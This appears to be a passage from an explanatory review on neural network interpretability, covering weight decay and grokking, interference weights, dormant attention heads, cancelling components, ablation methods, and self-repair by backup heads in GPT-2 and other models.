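The network had largely learned the trigonometric mechanism well before its performance on new pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues conclude that performance improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised solution, which had been interfering.

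Each epoch was a single step, so by the decay formula an idle weight in this network would shrink to 37% of its size in 1,000 epochs. If the memorising weights had fallen idle at epoch 1,400, they would have shrunk to 0.03% of their size by the time cleanup began. The gradient must therefore have maintained at least part of the memorised solution for much of circuit formation, presumably because that solution still helped on the training pairs. Cleanup lasted 4,600 epochs, long enough to shrink an idle weight to 1% of its size, so the memorised solution probably lasted only briefly after the training loss stopped supporting it.

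Cleanup was also incomplete, since deleting everything except the key frequencies from the finished network cut the already tiny test loss by 70%. The embedding matrix had a sixth prominent frequency that later parts of the network did not appear to use much. An idle sixth frequency would have vanished after tens of thousands of epochs, so the gradient was probably maintaining it for some reason.

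Studies disagree about how much of this depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, and did so later when decay was weaker. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise describes a late phase in which decay dominates. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without any weight decay and with growing weights, so cleanup by decay can't be the only way networks come to grok. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted the time to grok across 384 configurations and found it proportional to $\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64}$. If that time were just how long decay takes to clear away idle weights, both exponents would be close to −1. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) separates compression from generalisation in a network trained on nested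 parentheses. Switching off decay after grokking lowered accuracy by only 0.009, so the new mechanism did not need decay to persist.

### What a large weight does and doesn't reveal

The decay formula suggests that a part that is still large after decay has had time to act is probably maintained by its gradient, or shares its weights with something useful. If decay has been weak, recent or absent, size is weak evidence of whether the part is still in use. No study cited here tests this inference on a component known to have lost its function, but work from 2026 is relevant to it.

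There is good evidence that training can still change an unused part if it shares weights with a used one. Some language models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them as outputs. A token that never occurs in training still gets a gradient in that matrix, because training keeps lowering its score as a possible output. Liu and colleagues found near-zero vectors for usable tokens in 67 of 190 models with separate matrices and in none of 101 models with a shared one.

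Sager and colleagues tested the role of the gradient more directly, in networks trained on modular addition using Adam with L2 regularisation. They found that whether a neuron stayed large depended on the ratio of its gradient to its decay. Normally, about 84 of 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. When the researchers scaled each neuron's decay in proportion to its gradient, no neurons ended up that way. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay, about 92 neurons ended up nearly unused.

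AdamW, however, can keep a weight large without any useful gradient. Gradients vary from batch to batch, so even a useless weight gets a noisy one, and AdamW rescales that noise to a normal step size. In the simplest model, noise adds about $\eta^2$ to the average squared weight at each step, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda w^2$. The two balance at

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}},$$

which is about 0.045 at OLMo 2 1B's peak learning rate. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that the weight matrices in the model's main body sat at 0.80 to 0.98 times the balance value between steps 70,000 and 300,000. Their typical weight was thus about as large as noise alone would have made it.

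Attention matrices are also hard to interpret. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, argue that decay should leave the matrix products in attention heads with fewer independent directions. Yet Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that these products kept nearly all their directions at the usual decay of 0.1. Raising the decay to 1.0 roughly halved the number of directions in the query-key products but hardly affected the value-output products. The remaining directions may all be useful, or noise may be sustaining some of them.

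A better version of the rule would be based on a part's specific structure instead of its size. Noise can keep an idle head's weights large, but it can't preserve the arrangement that makes the head attend to, say, the token after an earlier match. Wang and Aitchison show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates with a memory of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. At OLMo 2 1B's peak learning rate, that is about 25,000 steps. If a recognisable attention pattern lasts many times that long, gradients have probably been renewing it.

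Even then, the part may only supply a constant, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons seemed to. In one set of Sager and colleagues' AdamW networks, 20 to 50 neurons had large effects under zero ablation, but replacing them with their average activation changed accuracy by at most 0.003.

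## Why do a part's size and its ablation effect disagree?

Some large weights hardly change the output because the inputs that would make them important rarely or never occur. Removing some parts that contribute nothing useful has a large effect, either because another part cancels them or because later layers depend on a constant they supply. A researcher can therefore mistake a by-product of training for a vestigial part, or a vestigial part for one the network still uses.

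### Large weights that do almost nothing

The clearest evidence comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code, without weight decay. The model has only 2.9 million parameters, so they could examine its connections in unusual detail.

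The network does not store the connection between an input token and an output token as a single number. Each input token $i$ has an embedding $e_i$, a list of 256 numbers that enters the residual stream. Each output token $j$ has a matching list $u_j$ in the unembedding, which reads from the stream. The strength of the direct connection between them is

$$w_{ij} = u_j \cdot e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{256} u_{jk}\,e_{ik}.$$

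This connection is a *virtual weight*, because it is computed from the stored weights but isn't stored itself. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives 16.8 million such connections, but the two matrices that produce them hold only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each connection separately. If it changes the embedding of "IN" to improve one prediction, it also changes the connections from "IN" to other tokens.

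Turner and colleagues applied the same method to the rest of the network. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out the connections among tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

They scored these weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ into the logit of token $j$, it is

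$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source (1 if the input token is present, 0 if not), $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can do almost nothing. When its source is present, a weight of 1 into a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.08, but the same weight into a token with probability 0.0001 scores only 0.00005.

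A weight's *helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when a researcher removes that weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for a sample of weights.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations in capitals. The "utions" connection is an interference weight, a useless or harmful connection that exists because many connections share too few dimensions.

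When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of virtual weights, the model's loss on new text rose by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms), from 3.38. Removing 85% raised the loss by under 0.1 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more.

The 70% of connections can't all be interference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, so the 70% must include many weights that help slightly. The total benefit from the helpful weights in the sample was also about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Size is sometimes a good guide to helpfulness. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and led to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

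In an earlier and explicitly preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to reproduce a known set of connections among 128 features through only 16 dimensions. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the weights of such a network by importance and set the low-ranked ones to zero. The filtered network had a lower loss than the intact one, so the interference weights had been raising the loss somewhat.

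### Interference needs no earlier function

Like a vestigial component, an interference weight is visible but doesn't contribute. However, it may never have contributed, whereas a vestigial component once did. In the simplest network that Olah and colleagues studied, 100 features pass through 20 dimensions and should come out unchanged. The task requires no connections between different features, but training produces them anyway. When the group trained a second copy from another random start, the two copies had similar real weights but unrelated interference weights.

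For "utions", the training data are enough to rule out a useful past. When "IN" is the current token, removing a direct weight $w$ into token $j$ changes the loss on that prediction by

$$\ln\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-w})\big) + w\cdot\mathbf{1}[j \text{ is the correct next token}].$$

The second term is $w$ when $j$ is correct and zero otherwise. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the second term is always zero, and the first is negative whenever $w$ is positive. Removing this weight would therefore have lowered the loss at any point in training when it was positive. A negative weight would have helped by suppressing "utions", but the finished network has a positive one. This argument works only for connections that never have a correct use. For a weight that sometimes helps, a researcher would have to measure its effect at earlier checkpoints.

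Interference also complicates the idea that gradient descent removes harmful parts, because that idea assumes a part has its own weights. Gradient descent can weaken the link from "IN" to "utions" only by changing vectors that thousands of other connections also use. The gradient for doing so is small, because the model already gives "utions" a very low probability. Weight decay can't weaken this link alone either, because it shrinks the whole embedding, which also weakens connections the model needs.

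### Heads that are silent on some inputs

A component can also appear idle because the test inputs don't trigger its function. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. On such inputs, many heads put nearly all their attention on the first token, from which they copy almost nothing. The first token is then an *attention sink*, and the head is *dormant* on that input.

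Guo, Pai and colleagues (*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, 2024) reproduced this in a one-layer transformer with a single head. In their task, the next token usually depended only on the current one, but after any of three trigger tokens the network had to copy the token before the trigger. The head was active on the triggers and dormant everywhere else. Zeroing the attention layer made the network's copying worse than random guessing but left its other predictions unaffected.

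They then found a similar head in Llama 2-7B, a language model from Meta. Head 25 in layer 16 is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia. A researcher who tested only Wikipedia text could easily mistake this head for a vestigial component.

Dormancy builds up during training. In the one-layer network, prediction errors had nearly vanished after 1,000 steps, but attention to the first token kept growing and the first token's contribution kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. When a head's output would make predictions worse, training moves its attention towards the token that contributes least, and the extra attention leads training to shrink that token's contribution further. In a simplified version of the network, they proved that the attention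 score for the first token grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ with training time $t$ if that token's contribution is small and constant.

Producing almost no output on some inputs can be part of an attention head's function. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained a single head on a task that required it to suppress its output on some inputs only, so a permanently inactive head could not solve it. The head learned to switch its output off using an attention sink.

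### How many heads are inactive?

The idea that many heads are dispensable dates from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). The researchers removed, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in the part of an English–French translation model that reads the source sentence. Only eight removals significantly changed translation quality, and four of those improved it. But when they removed heads together from across the whole model, starting with those estimated to be least important, they could take out only about 20% before quality fell noticeably, and removing more made it drop sharply. In a version of the language model BERT, the figure was 40%.

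In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how many heads are inactive on a given input. On 14 models, they tested 12 scores, including the size of a head's output and its average attention to the first token. For each input, they zeroed every head that a score marked as inactive, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

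On average, the researchers could zero 12.18% of heads and keep accuracy within one percentage point of the original. When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could zero only 4.61%. The gap was largest in the OLMo 2 family. In one OLMo 2 model, they could zero 20.60% of heads using the best alternative score but only 2.14% using attention to the first token. The most reliable score was the size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, which was among the three best scores for 13 of the 14 models.

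The heads that make up the 12% change with every input, so a head that is inactive on a history question could be necessary for a chemistry question. The figure is also somewhat high, since it uses whichever score worked best for each model on the same exam. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can stay the same while the model becomes less confident in its answers.

Studies disagree on whether removing a part that looks dormant has little effect. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single attention heads from three language models and found that the heads that attended most to the first token consistently had little effect on MMLU accuracy. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studied models that process several kinds of media, found heads with similar sink scores whose removal had opposite effects on performance.

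Concentrated attention is no better a sign that a head is working. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large ablation effect. An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but the head's effect also depends on what it copies and how later layers use that information.

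### Parts that cancel each other

The opposite error is to credit a useless part with a function because removing it changes the output. Suppose three components contribute 3, 2 and −2 to an output whose correct value is 3.

| Components removed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | – |
| The one that adds 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |
| The one that subtracts 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | +2 |
| Both | 3 | 0 |

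Removing either member of the pair shifts the output by 2, so a study that ablates one component at a time would count both as important. Removing both changes nothing, because their contributions cancel. Backup components produce the reverse pattern, in which removing one changes little but removing both changes the output.

The language model that Turner and colleagues studied contains a close match. One of its features responds to line breaks, mostly in blocks of code that declare variables or functions. Token position affects this feature both directly and through the attention layer, and the two signals nearly cancel. The largest positive direct weights into the feature come from token positions, so the direct weights alone suggest that it depends on position. But across 271 passages, a rise of 1 in one signal went with a fall of 0.993 in the other, so their sum was roughly constant.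 Even at its largest, the sum was only about 30% of what the feature needs to activate.

The feature mostly detects line breaks in another way. Attention to nearby code pushes it towards activating, and negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens keep it off when the current token is a space or tab. These negative weights were among the most helpful, but a researcher looking for the largest positive weights would have missed them. According to the arithmetic in the table, removing one of the position signals would disturb the feature's input far more than removing both.

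Mean ablation solves this problem only when a component's output is constant. In the toy example, the component always adds 2, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. The position signals vary, so if one component adds $p$ and another subtracts $p$, replacing the first with its average $\bar p$ leaves an error of $\bar p - p$ at each position. The reliable test is to ablate both components together.

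One component of a cancelling pair could be vestigial. If a network no longer needed a component, adding a second one to cancel it might be easier during training than removing it. Ablating the first component alone would then make it look important. Turner and colleagues' measurements come from a finished network, so they can't show whether the position signals arose this way.

### Parts that supply only a constant

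Zero ablation can also greatly exaggerate the role of a component whose output hardly varies. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) found an extreme case in Llama 2-7B. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the residual stream for a short sentence were enormous. The largest was about 2,000, while the typical size was 0.2. The enormous numbers stayed nearly the same whatever the text.

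Setting the four numbers to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75% and made its loss on ordinary text too large to compute. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance depends on these numbers being large, but not on their slight variation. Sun and colleagues also trained models with an explicit constant in each attention head, and those models did not develop massive activations.

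Other models vary widely in how much they depend on such constants. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wide range of models. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to 26 million. In GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B, it made almost no difference. Replacing the activations with their average was harmless in nearly every case.

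A simple calculation shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose a component's output $A$ feeds straight into the network's output, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across inputs. The average squared change in the output is then:

| Replacement for $A$ | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ |
| Its value on another random input | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Its mean | $\sigma^2$ |

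For Yavuz's capital-city neurons ($\mu = 2.53$, $\sigma = 0.12$), zero ablation gives 6.42 and mean ablation gives 0.014, so zero ablation makes the component look about 445 times as important.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

The mean can still cause spoofing. If a component outputs 0 when a word is absent and 10 when it is present, the mean might be 5, a value that later layers never received in training. The least harmful constant that Li and Janson searched for keeps such damage to a minimum. They call the method optimal ablation and define the constant as

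$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\,M(X)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact network's prediction on input $X$, $M_a(X)$ is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. In practice, Li and Janson start with $a$ at the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

Replacing a component's output with the best constant provably has an effect at least as small as any other replacement that carries no information about the input. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so neither can have a smaller effect than the best one. Resample ablation uses many different values, so its expected effect is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. Any effect these methods have beyond that of the best constant therefore counts as spoofing.

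Li and Janson compared each ablation method with a more targeted one on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The targeted method replaces the names in the prompt with random ones, so it removes little except the information of interest. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was the closest to the targeted method's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation also works on tasks where researchers can't easily pair each prompt with an altered version like this.

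A near-zero effect under optimal ablation doesn't show whether the network needs the constant. The method also can't reveal that two parts cancel each other if it ablates only one of them.

Zero ablation still has uses. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used it to measure the effect of switching off a group of heads completely, and reports that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group from another. The two methods can also agree. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads most important for mathematical word problems in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. Such close agreement is good evidence that the heads' input-specific output matters for the task.

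### Errors in the experiment itself

An ablation can also mislead because it removes the wrong thing or because the measure is too crude. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes natural-looking code that was meant to zero one head in GPT-2 but acted after the layer had mixed its heads' outputs, so it removed a slice of the mixture. The effects it measured were almost uncorrelated (0.057) with those of a correct ablation, and the five most important heads under each method did not overlap.

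Accuracy can also hide effects. GPT-2 scored 0% on Huang's arithmetic task, so no ablation could make it do worse. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer can show changes in both cases.

Using log-probability and correct ablations, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Their average effect was 0.412 nats, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weak. Removing them affected copying more than arithmetic by 0.139 nats. In a larger repeat, the difference was only 0.056 nats, which random sets of heads often matched. Removing the five heads may therefore disrupt the network in general rather than copying in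 particular.

### Telling the rivals apart

The table lists these explanations and the test that separates each from a leftover.

| Rival explanation | What a simple test suggests | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Interference weight | Large but idle, so a leftover | Look for any earlier checkpoint at which the weight helped |
| Dormant head | Idle, so a leftover | Ablate it on other kinds of input |
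| Backup or self-repair | Idle, so a leftover | Measure its direct effect, and ablate it together with parts that could cover for it |
| Crude measure | Idle, so a leftover | Use log-probability instead of accuracy |
| Cancelling pair | Large effect, so working | Ablate both members together |
| Constant supplier | Large effect, so working | Use mean or optimal ablation |
| General disruption | Large effect, so working | Compare with other heads from the same layer and with an unrelated task |

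## Can ablation wake a silent backup, and are backups leftovers?

If an attention head looks like part of a mechanism but ablating it has almost no effect, it may be a backup rather than a leftover. Ablating it together with the heads it could compensate for often shows which it is. The first backups described, in GPT-2 small, are still the best studied, though nobody knows how they arose.

### Name movers and their backups

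GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to steer later attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

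The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues found them by measuring each head's direct effect on the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They then used the heads' weights to confirm that these heads copy names. Over 95% of the time, the name a name mover attends to is among the five tokens it promotes most, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

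When the researchers ablated the three name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| Part of the model | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
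| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers had directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, yet ablating them lowered it by only 0.28. (The heads' contributions don't add up to the total because other parts of the model contribute too.) The eight backups tripled their average contribution from +0.07 to +0.21, as did head 10.6 individually, while a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. The backups made up for less than half of the lost 2.52. The combined contribution of the remaining 133 heads changed just as much, from lowering the logit difference to slightly raising it.

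To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The response was also gradual, which suggests that the backups don't simply switch on when a head fails. As the researchers turned the name movers down by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the backups' output grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

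### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the self-repair that follows an ablation as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If nothing downstream reacts, the two changes are equal and the self-repair is zero. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation for the three name movers, using the logit difference, gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of their direct effect.

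Repair on ordinary text is usually less complete. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated every head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, over a million tokens. Later parts of the model partly compensated for many of the heads, as also happened in other models. The amount of compensation varied enormously from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

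Rushing and Nanda think this does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that underestimating them, even by a large fraction, rarely changes which ones a researcher includes. This argument doesn't apply to vestigial components, because a researcher looking for those is interested in the heads whose measured effect is close to zero. For these heads, a modest amount of repair can determine whether a head is judged vestigial.

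McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, and named it the Hydra effect. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole layer at a time. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

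The later MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model, many of them lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer no longer promoted it. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the recovery came from the MLP layers' weaker suppression. Much of the recovery that looks like the work of a backup is therefore reduced suppression.

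### Repair without a substitute

Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It differs from coincidental cancellation because the later component's subtraction depends on the early component's output.

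Heads 10.7 and 11.10 behave like this in the name task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on text in general. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", this lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. The mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text and improves the model's predictions overall.

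Without the name movers, the two heads have much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculate that this drop in suppression explains 39% of the self-repair in the name task. It probably also accounts for a large part of the change in the "other 133 heads" in the table above. The figure may not apply to other models. In the Pythia models, similar heads help with the name task because they suppress the repeated, wrong name most.

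Individual MLP neurons can also reduce their suppression after an ablation. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But which neuron responded depended on the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, so a search for a fixed set of spare neurons would probably find nothing.

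In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, neighbouring layers' additions to the residual stream pointed partly in opposite directions. The additions' cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the next layer's correction, which would produce some self-repair without any backup. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the repair in the name task.

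### The part played by LayerNorm

Some self-repair requires no change in any later head or neuron. Just before the unembedding, a normalisation layer (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the new factor $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing but LayerNorm after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

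$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the slightly magnified loss of the head's own contribution.

Even a small change in the factor matters, because the logit is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.20, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The self-repair is 0.19, nearly two fifths of the head's direct effect.

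Ablation shortens the stream because the output of a head that supports the right answer usually points in a similar direction to the outputs of other supporting components. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Resample ablation lowered the factor on 91% of those tokens, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

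Across several models, LayerNorm made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They recommend either holding the normalisation factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

Gong and colleagues applied the second remedy to GPT-2. When they fixed the LayerNorm factors throughout the network, the backups' ablation effects still grew 81% as much as before, while the average growth among other heads fell below zero. The backups' response is therefore mostly real, and LayerNorm had been making unrelated heads look slightly like backups.

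### How single ablations mislead

On the usual tests of a finished network, a backup looks just like a vestigial component. The eight backups in GPT-2 small attend to the right name 5.8 times as much as other heads do, so they have a high structural score. But when Gong and colleagues ranked 141 heads (all except the name movers) by the effect of ablating each one alone, none of the eight was in the top 20.

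Better measurements of the intact network can't always solve this. Gong and colleagues prove the point with a small constructed model whose output depends on

$$q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is gone, and $b$ is the backup's activation, normally 1. With $q = 1$, the expression equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and its gradient is zero, exactly as for a component that connects to nothing. With $q = 0$, the output is simply $b$. Only removing the main component reveals the difference.

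Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate head twice. A researcher chooses a set of main components, ablates each candidate with that set present and again with it removed, and ranks the candidates by

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect with the set removed} - \text{effect with the set present}.$$

Here "effect" is the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution. Subtracting the ordinary effect keeps heads that are always important from outranking the backups. The calculation reflects every interaction between the candidate and the removed set, but it doesn't show which member the candidate covers for. It also takes little compute. Testing 141 candidates took 283 ablated runs over the prompts.

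Conditional co-ablation ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 50% for guessing. The result also held under mean and resample ablation. To test whether any equally damaging removal would work as well, the group searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in damage and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

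In another test, before removing anything, Gong and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the right name and have name-copying weights but contribute little to the output. They found five, three of which were among the eight known backups. Once the name movers were removed, these five heads carried 0.51 of the repair on average across the group's measurements, compared with 0.13 for similar heads from the same layers. A researcher who had studied only the intact model could easily have called all five vestigial.

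Conditional co-ablation has two limits as a test for leftovers. The researcher must know which components a candidate might be covering for, and a wrong guess will make a backup look idle. The test is also much less accurate outside the name task. In 12 tests on four kinds of head, growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so a head with no growth could still be a backup.

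### Several heads sharing one job

Single ablations can also miss heads that are all working at once. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories that sometimes included a codeword, which the model later had to repeat. Four heads in the first layer attended strongly to the codeword. Zeroing them at step 4,000 of training gave these results.

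| Heads zeroed | Accuracy on the codeword |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 |

The accuracy losses from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.37, but removing all four together lowered accuracy by 0.69. None of the four can be a backup that responds to another's removal, because heads in the same layer work in parallel on the same input. More likely, each adds part of the same signal, and later layers still work when most of that signal remains but not when all of it is gone. Accuracy is a crude measure and probably exaggerates the difference.

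The joint result still doesn't prove that every member of the set contributes. Head 3 attends to the codeword about 42 times as strongly as to an average position, yet the damage from removing it alone was only 0.012. Xu concludes that the full effect requires removing all four heads, but did not test removing only the other three. If that did as much damage as removing all four, head 3 would be a plausible vestige. Set ablation can show that a group does something, but to find out whether one member contributes, a researcher has to compare removing the whole group with removing every member except that one.

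Xu also repeated the joint ablation at other checkpoints. It cut accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396 at step 800 and from 0.995 to 0.173 at step 10,000. The group was important throughout, so there is no sign that other heads took over its function.

### Where backups might come from

According to the leftover hypothesis, a backup was once the main head for a task, was replaced by a head that did it better, and kept the ability. Such a head would be a leftover by origin but not strictly vestigial, because ablating it together with its successor has an effect.

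Weight decay makes a purely idle backup unlikely to last, so one that has survived a long time probably does something useful on other inputs, unless decay was weak. The backups in GPT-2 small fit this pattern. Rushing and Nanda saw them moving names on more varied text even with the name movers intact, so they are not merely the reserves they appear to be on the name task.

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which explains backup heads without assuming that they lost an earlier role. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token, and each layer improves it. Several heads can move names, and all respond to the same signal that a name is needed. The earliest head moves the name, which weakens the signal for the rest. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal persists and a later head responds.

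Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names. Some heads in other parts of GPT-2 models also do less when researchers add the heads' own output to their input, as if that output signaled that the job was done. But induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to get repaired, so the hypothesis can't describe every head. It also doesn't cover the known backups in layer 9. They come too early to receive the output of the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so their own output can't change when those name movers are removed.

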